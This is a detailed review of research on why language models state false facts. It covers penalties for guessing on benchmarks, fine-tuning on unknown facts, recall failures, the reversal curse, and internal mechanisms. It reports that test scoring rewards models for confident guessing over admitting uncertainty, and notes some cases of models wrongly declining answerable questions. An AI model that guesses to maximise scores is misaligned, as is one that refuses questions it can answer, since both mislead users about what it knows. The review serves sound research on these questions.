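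On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

This shows that the incentive exists, but how much of the guessing it causes is less clear. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose training data and methods partly based on test scores, but they did not measure how those choices affect guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers don't always decide by accuracy alone.

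### Taking points off for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty like the one that Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA, but tied to a level of confidence. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. An answer with a probability q of being right then earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (q − t) ÷ (1 − t)

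which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) The table shows the average score for answering at four levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
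| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, a model that is 60% confident should answer when a wrong answer loses 1 point and decline when it loses 3. Giving 0.75 points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same choices as the 3-point penalty.

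Several Indian entrance exams use penalties like this, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in each question, a practice they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will do best under one penalty and a model that often guesses will do best under another, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every setting by guessing when there is no penalty for a mistake and declining when the penalty is large. They also want the established tests to adopt the rule, so that models no longer rank lower on the main leaderboards for answering "I don't know".

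They concede that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that correctly declines to answer when the question states a penalty for errors may still guess when someone just asks for a birthday.

### What happened when researchers changed the scoring

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues test open rubrics on the SimpleQA questions, using four leading models of late 2025 and a simple self-check. The model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The table gives percentages for questions that mentioned no scoring rule. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

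| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with self-check | Wrong with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point, the check raised all four models' scores.

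Kalai and colleagues then put the scoring rule into the question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised the net score per 100 questions from 2 to 22 points for Grok 4, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 7 to 14 for Claude and from 43 to 46 for Gemini. Adding the self-check raised all four scores again. The models could therefore hold back some of the doubtful answers they gave when the question didn't mention a penalty.

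However, they didn't decline questions often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the self-check, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

When wrong answers carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined. Accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points, so the check appeared to help in this case too. This makes the results look more uniform than they are, because declining to answer can't improve a score when mistakes aren't penalized.

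No one retrained the models in this experiment, so it does not show whether new scoring rules would lead developers to build models that guess less. Other researchers have put the penalty into reinforcement learning. TruthRL, a method from 2025, deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which should teach a model to answer when it is more than 50% confident. A model trained this way has only one level of caution. Explicit Risk Thresholding was an earlier attempt to train one model for many levels. It put a target p in the prompt and deducted p/(1 − p) points for a mistake, but the model made about the same number of errors whatever the target was.

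*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a technical reason for this failure. During training, the model answers each question several times. The training method subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose a model gives six wrong answers in eight attempts and declines to answer in the other two. Subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation gives −0.58 for each wrong answer and 1.73 for each refusal. These values are the same whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. That size affects the result only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

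He and colleagues left out the division. They also multiplied all the rewards by a factor that shrinks for high targets, so that the largest penalties would not dominate training, and they phased this factor in. After this training, a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) declined more questions when the target was higher. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, on average over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, the model did about as well as one trained in the usual way, so it had lost little ability.

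The average accuracy of 81% is short of the 90% target, and accuracy varies widely between subjects. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a larger model with 30 billion parameters met every target up to 90% that He and colleagues tested.

On a revised version of SimpleQA, the same model could correctly answer only 8% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted averaged 37 percentage points below the target. A model trained without any penalty had the same shortfall, to the nearest point. The new training improved the model's score by making it decline to answer more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

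He et al. explain that errors on SimpleQA mostly reflect missing knowledge, so the model has few right answers to separate from the wrong ones. A scoring penalty can teach a model to act on its doubts, but the result suggests that it works poorly if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both models are small, and a leading model that knows far more of the answers might do better.

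### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Post-training can also cause errors through the examples it uses. Much of it is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on questions paired with example answers. If an answer contains a fact the base model never learned, the example trains the model to state something it has no basis for. Several researchers suspected that this would teach models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

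They first had to find out what the model knew. They took questions about people, places and organisations from a dataset based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 sampled ones. This gave four groups:

- Highly known (24% of questions): the greedy answer was always correct.
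- Maybe known (23%): the greedy answer was correct for some of the prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the greedy answer was never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was correct. Asked where Benedict is, for instance, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions outside the training set. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Performance peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. As the model went on to learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell.

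The table shows accuracy for sets made up of a single group. "Early" is the point of best performance and "late" is after 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole set.

| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, early | All test questions, late | Highly known questions, early | Highly known questions, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
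| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's greedy answer to the highly known questions was always correct. After it had memorised a set of unknown facts, it answered only 56% of those questions correctly (last row).

The damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set made up of such facts. The damage also spread to other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give answers not grounded in its existing knowledge. Right-or-wrong tests reward much the same behaviour.

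Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown examples. The researchers also tried keeping these examples but replacing their answers with "I don't know". When half the examples were unknown, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43% right at its best point. The model trained on the new answers responded to 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Per 100 questions, that means 36 correct answers instead of 43, but 22 wrong ones instead of 57. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the same idea at scale by matching the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining.

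That experiment covered only one model and short answers. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic finding with invented biographies, which let them control exactly what a model knew. They taught a small Qwen model the birth year, death year, university and field of study of some invented people, and left others out. Then they fine-tuned it on questions in which all those about one kind of fact, such as the university, were about people it hadn't learned about. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learned about, and it also fell on real questions from Wikidata. Key experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, supported the findings.

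The mix of familiar and unfamiliar people mattered more than the total amount of new material. When some familiar people remained among the university questions, accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of unfamiliar people rose. When Dang and colleagues removed the familiar people from those questions, even a few unfamiliar ones greatly reduced accuracy. Including a small number of familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model still had the old facts and had only become worse at using them.

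## Does a wrong answer mean the model lacks the fact?

A model can get a question wrong even though it has learned the answer. The fine-tuning experiments with invented people suggested this, because a few familiar examples late in training restored much of the lost accuracy. To find out how common such errors are, researchers ask for the same fact twice, first as plainly as possible and then in a harder setting, such as after misleading text or as one step in a comparison. A model that fails both times probably lacks the fact, while one that fails only in the harder setting has the fact but did not use it.

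A model that lacks the fact has to look it up or decline to answer. If the model has the fact, a different prompt or a second attempt may produce the right answer, and a self-check may find it among the model's other outputs.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues tested three small open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They drew 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. The researchers concluded that the model lacked the fact if none of the six answers was correct, and that it knew the fact if all six were. They left out the questions in between, which made up only about 5% in a trial.

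They then repeated the known questions with four different prompts:

- The "truthful" prompt asked for accurate, fact-based answers.
- The "persona" prompt asked for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother.
- The "Alice-Bob" prompt contained typing errors and told the model to answer as Bob, the weaker of two students, who only had to pass a test.
- The "snowballing" prompt began with three questions and wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

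The table shows the range across the three models and two question sets. The last column is calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that a model always answers wrong when it lacks the fact.

| Prompt | Errors on known questions | Known questions as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–12% | 4–10% |
| Persona | 4–13% | 5–11% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–14% | 5–12% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 7–27% |

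Even in the snowballing condition, then, most of these models' errors were on questions that they had failed in all six plain attempts.

Surprisingly, a request for accuracy produced some errors on known questions. Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but with the truthful prompt it answered "Pacific Ocean". The request itself may not have caused these errors, because this prompt also had one worked example instead of the three in the first test. Some of the errors could also have been correct answers in different words, because the scoring looked for an exact match within the first five tokens.

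A further experiment by Simhi and colleagues supports this sorting of errors. Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on questions where the model lacked the fact.

A model that knows a fact may still give a wrong answer without showing doubt. *HACK* (2025) therefore proposes sorting errors by how certain the model is as well as by whether it knows the fact.

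### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Missing knowledge seems to explain far fewer errors in larger models, at least on facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If more than half of its eight responses to either task were right, they counted the fact as stored. They then removed the text and asked four questions about the fact, two in the order of the original sentence (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted the model as knowing the fact only if more than half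 of its responses to each of the four questions were right.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, which the paper calls "thinking", they still failed to recall 11% or 12%. By contrast, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, lacked 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%.

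Part of the gap between storing and recalling comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. The Wikipedia text, about 100 words long, may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess from it.

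The results for obscure subjects are harder to explain this way, because the definitions are the same for every fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

Reasoning also helped mainly with stored facts. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

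This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts seen only once. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when choosing training text, and many other websites copy it. A birthday that appeared in a single obituary would be much harder to store.

### Two scientists and one deciding fact

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models use what they know when comparing two people. Its test, TrapQA, has one part about scientists and one about everyday decisions.

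For the first part, Scientist QA, they collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and selected the pairs with the most similar careers. Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists in a pair, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectureship, was a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

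In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both questions correctly has enough information to choose between the two men. The table shows the results as percentages for eight model settings, with web search turned off.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Both facts right when asked separately | Wrong choices when both facts were right | Share of wrong choices with both facts right |
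|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1 | 97.7 | 2.6 | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8 | 85.5 | 7.9 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9 | 76.3 | 19.0 | 60.7 |
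| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 55.1 |

Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, and in six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors were on pairs for which the model got both facts right. For example, Claude with low thinking answered both separate questions correctly for 2,233 pairs but chose the wrong scientist in 424 of them. More thinking greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it wrote the questions.

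Badly written questions are unlikely to explain many of the errors. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. The models could make the comparison when they didn't also have to recall the facts.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. The researchers asked each separate yes-or-no question only once, so a model that doesn't know the answer has an even chance of getting it right. Claude with low thinking got exactly one of the two facts right for 667 pairs, and chose the wrong scientist in 266 of these. If it knew one fact in each of these pairs and guessed the other at random, there should be about one lucky guess for every unlucky one. About 667 other pairs would then be wrongly counted as fully known, with about 266 errors among them. Luck could therefore explain well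 over half of the 424 errors that Claude seemed to make despite knowing both facts.

The same calculation would explain 468 of the 600 such errors DeepSeek made without reasoning, but only 16 of the 57 Gemini made with low thinking. It probably overstates the role of luck, because some wrong answers are settled false beliefs, not guesses. For Claude with high thinking, it predicts 107 errors, but only 66 occurred. Gemini's results are therefore the best evidence that a model can have both facts and still choose wrongly. For the other models, the share of errors made despite knowledge may be much lower than the table suggests. Asking each separate question several times, as Simhi and colleagues did, would have made this clearer.

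In all eight settings, the model also chose wrongly more often when it missed the fact about the wrong candidate (that Einstein won the prize) than when it missed the other fact. Gemini with high thinking chose wrongly 40% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second, although there were only 66 cases in total.

These errors are hard to catch with self-checks. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528 and SelfCheckGPT 0.580, both little better than guessing. A checker that could read the two scientists' profiles reached 0.987. Asking models to rate their own confidence worked for some but not others. Gemini with low thinking averaged 97 out of 100 when it was right and 76 when it was wrong, while DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 in both cases.

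### Should you walk to the car wash?

The second part of TrapQA consists of 500 everyday decisions with two options each. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because it is so close, but the car has to be there to be washed. One reply printed in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives trouble walking as a possible reason to drive but never mentions washing the car.

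The test has 500 similar questions. In one, a tester is waiting to check the brakes on a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning 36.4%. Between them, the four models got 211 different questions wrong.

A recommendation to leave the trailer behind is bad advice, but it isn't a false statement about history or science, so the results show only indirectly how a model uses facts it has learned. Unlike the scientist questions, these questions have no separate test of whether the model knows the fact the decision depends on. A leading model very likely knows that a car wash needs a car, but the test doesn't show that it does.

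A correct answer is also ambiguous. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may recommend driving because it has noticed that the car must be at the car wash, or just because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, they suggest a second question in which the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understands the problem should now say "walk".

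They wrote 100 such pairs, in which a small edit reverses the better choice, and checked them with human raters. When the hidden requirement applied, Claude Opus 4.6 met it every time and GPT-5.4 met it 92% of the time. When the edit removed the requirement, Claude still acted as if it applied in 18% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 31%, compared with 10% for the human raters. TrapQA's everyday questions have no such counterparts, so a low error rate on them may partly reflect a tendency to choose the more cautious option.

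The same doubt applies to some remedies. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times and got no correct answers. When the prompt made the model describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, 17 of 20 answers were correct. This suggests the model had the necessary knowledge, but the study used only the question to which "drive" is the right answer. Li and colleagues tested a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement but did not help the model tell the two versions of a question apart.

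### Does word frequency explain the errors?

To explain such errors, Hu and colleagues propose that a model picks out a cue in the prompt and then recalls what usually goes with it. The car-wash question has two cues, "50 meters" and "car wash". Training text often connects short distances with walking, so in their account the model follows the distance cue. They call this a shortcut and offer a theorem to show that the model will follow the more frequent association.

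Write z for the prompt, k* for the cue that leads to the right answer, kₛ for the shortcut cue, and π for how often a cue occurs in the training text. By Bayes' rule, the model's relative preference for the shortcut cue is

P(kₛ | z) ÷ P(k* | z) = [P(z | kₛ) ÷ P(z | k*)] × [π(kₛ) ÷ π(k*)]

The first bracket measures how well the prompt fits each cue, and the second measures how much more often the shortcut cue occurs. If the shortcut cue is four times as common but the prompt fits the right cue ten times better, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the right cue.

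The theorem assumes that the first bracket equals 1. In other words, once the prompt has brought up the two cues, nothing else in it makes one more likely than the other. With that assumption, the odds in the example become 4 to 1 in favour of the shortcut. Hu and colleagues make a matching assumption about tasks, written t, which stand for what the model does with a cue. Their conclusion is

P(wrong | z) ÷ P(right | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) ÷ π(k*, t*)] × [P(wrong | z; kₛ, tₛ) ÷ P(right | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

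where ≳ means "at least approximately as large as". The first bracket is at least 1 because the paper defines a shortcut as the more frequent combination of cue and task. The second is at least 1 because of a further assumption that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as confidently as the right route does.

This is close to assuming the conclusion. If a model ignores what the prompt implies about which cue matters, and goes by frequency alone, it will of course choose the more frequent one. The interesting question is whether models do ignore it, and the theorem can't answer that. (The printed proof also drops a factor on the ground that it is bounded. That factor can be smaller than 1, which could reverse the result when the two frequencies are close.)

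Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for cues that rarely appear together in training text, because the model would have had little chance to learn which cue matters more. That is plausible for short distances and car washes. However, they could not examine the models' training text, so they cannot tell in advance which questions involve such rare combinations.

Their appendix has a more realistic version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each route by up to a factor of B, instead of having no effect. The shortcuts then win if they are more than B² times as frequent, which is more than nine times for B = 3. Applying this version requires values for B and the frequencies, but the experiments measure neither.

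Li and colleagues measured how much the prompt matters in seven open models. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the models' preference for walking there with their preference for walking to a coffee shop. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations. But in every model, the car wash moved the decision towards driving, and on average it multiplied the odds of driving by at least seven. Six models still answered "walk" at 100 metres because their preference for walking short distances was stronger than this effect. They switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

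The distance acts as a strong shortcut, as the theory predicts, but the car wash also affects the models' answers, so the theorem's central assumption doesn't fit its main example.

In all eight settings, models made fewer errors about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude with low thinking, for example, chose wrongly in 17% of those cases and 34% of the rest. These results also count against a simple frequency theory, in which models just prefer familiar names and so should make more errors in those cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular award, university or job. They may be right, but they have not measured how often those links occur either.

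*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of shortcuts, using simpler comparisons. The researchers asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the numbers, such as each river's length. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple statistical formula based on surface cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those were more reliable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size rely more on their numbers.

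### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported a gap that looked more like a failure to learn. A model that had learned "A is B" could not produce "B is A". They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave the models the description, the right name was no more likely than a random word, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

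Later work traced part of the problem to how models are trained. Most language models learn only to predict what comes next, so their training covers going from the name to the film but not from the film to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting what comes next, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. On a task that gave a name and asked for the description, GLM got about 80% right and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

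The gap is now much smaller in leading models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly recall 83% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. But facts from Wikipedia may well appear in both orders in the training text, so this is an easier test than the one with invented celebrities.

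Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions as multiple choice, and in that format the reversed ones were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models. They infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. That doesn't quite follow, because a multiple-choice question supplies the name. If a model is asked which band first played at the Boardwalk and the options include "Oasis", it can recall where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned. The result shows that the model has the fact, but not that it has a link from the club to the band.

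### When an irrelevant sentence changes the answer

A wrong answer can also come from other text in the prompt. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3 complete the sentence "The original language of A Secret was", and it answered "French". When they put a sentence about the Honda Civic in front, it answered "Japanese". Adding a sentence about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli changed its answer for another work from English to Italian.

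The test covered 39 kinds of fact, with about 106 million combinations of a question and an unrelated sentence. The added sentence changed 38% of Llama-3's answers and 48% of those from Mistral, another open model. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3 and from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral.

To see where the new answers came from, the researchers examined 500 candidate answers that had become likely only after the extra sentence. In 71% of cases, the candidate was of the right type for the question but took its content from the unrelated sentence. For example, the question about the film asks for a language and Honda suggests Japan, so the models combined the two into "Japanese" rather than simply copying a word from the prompt.

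The 4-point fall in accuracy is a safer guide than the 38% to how much the irrelevant sentence harmed Llama-3's use of facts. Llama-3 was wrong on more than half of the questions to begin with, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, rather than a known fact with an error. These were also base models, and finished chatbots may be better at ignoring such a sentence.

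Researchers have had a similar debate about arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 school maths problems from a public test and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions, and adding an irrelevant clause reduced scores by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning. But the drop from new names and numbers was already negligible for GPT-4o. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 open models, and larger numbers in the new versions accounted for half of those cases. Models tested in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still scored lower on altered problems, but by August 2026 the stronger models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior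 in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) coped with most changes to the 100 problems used in *GSM-Symbolic*. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did very badly when the researchers added distracting text.

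## What happens inside a model when it invents a fact?

If a model answers a question correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another, it has the fact, but the answers alone don't show where recall failed. Researchers therefore examine the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. Some look for patterns in these numbers that accompany wrong answers. Such patterns can help predict errors even if they don't help cause them. Other researchers change the numbers and check whether the answer changes too. If it does, those numbers can influence the answer.

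### Recalling a fact in two steps

A language model processes text in layers. The version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters has 32 of them, and for each token it keeps a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds two things to that state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately and seems to supply much of the factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the hidden state from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there, a technique called the logit lens.

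A model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in two steps. First, MLPs in the lower layers add attributes of Jordan, perhaps basketball, Chicago and the United States, to the hidden state at the last token of his name. Then attention in the upper layers selects the sport and moves it to the last token of the prompt, where the model writes "basketball".

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traces the errors of three small models to one step or the other. For each wrong answer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the end of the subject's name. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded the first step had worked and the second had failed.

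| Model | Correct answers (%) | Errors from step one, gathering attributes (%) | Errors from step two, extracting the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia | 24.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J | 26.6 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

The top 1% is a loose standard, since it covers 320 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. A common answer such as "French" could rank that high for many names even if the model has learned nothing definite about the person. Simhi and colleagues, who set a stricter standard for known facts, attribute most errors to missing knowledge.

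To test whether these parts of the model cause the errors, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name and kept the cases where it made the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped internal outputs, one at a time, between the noisy and original runs. Swaps in the lower MLPs mattered most for errors in the first step, and swaps in the upper attention layers mattered most for errors in the second. This is better evidence of a cause than the logit lens gives. But noise that happens to favour the right answer is not the same as successful recall, so the experiment may not show exactly what goes wrong in an ordinary answer.

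Self-checks would work better if a model were clearly less certain when it had gathered no useful attributes. Yu and colleagues write that it was, but their own figures suggest it was slightly more certain. The average entropy of the next token, which is higher when the model is less certain, was 4.54 for errors in the first step and 4.76 for errors in the second.

### When a known fact doesn't surface

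*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) looked only at facts that a model could give when prompted with some wordings but not others. For example, the chat version of Llama-2 correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field?", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

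The researchers tracked how highly the right answer ranked at each layer. When the model answered correctly, the right answer typically emerged around layer 20. At the layer where it ranked highest, it came first in 78% of cases on average. When the model failed, that figure was only 31%, so in most failures the right answer did not rank first at any layer. In some failures, it rose in the middle layers and then fell, mainly because of the MLPs near the end of the model.

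Jiang and colleagues then trained a classifier on how the probability of the model's chosen word changed from layer to layer. It separated failed from successful answers with 88% accuracy. The classifier is less useful for catching false statements than this accuracy suggests, because only about half of the failures in a sample of about 200 named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or uncertain replies, like the one about Barrow, which a reader can notice without access to the hidden states.

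### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could avoid many inventions by declining to answer whenever it had no attributes to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found that small models have an internal signal for whether they can recall any. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

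They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a "feature", its weight a is zero when the feature is inactive, and b is a constant. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and on unknown names. The features that best separated the two did so for all four kinds of name. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine" presented as a Beatles song, and a corresponding feature for known names was active on the real versions.

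To see what these features do, Ferrando and colleagues added a large multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden states from the end of the name onwards. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names:

- With the unknown-name feature turned up, the smaller Gemma chat model declined to answer almost every question. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player.
- With the known-name feature turned up, it declined slightly less often. In one example, it invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.
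- When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, it declined far less often.

The third result matters most because it shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction, while the first two show only that a strong intervention can change the answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

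The features also affect the second step of recall. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced the upper layers' attention to the name, even when the name was known, so less information about the subject could reach the end of the prompt.

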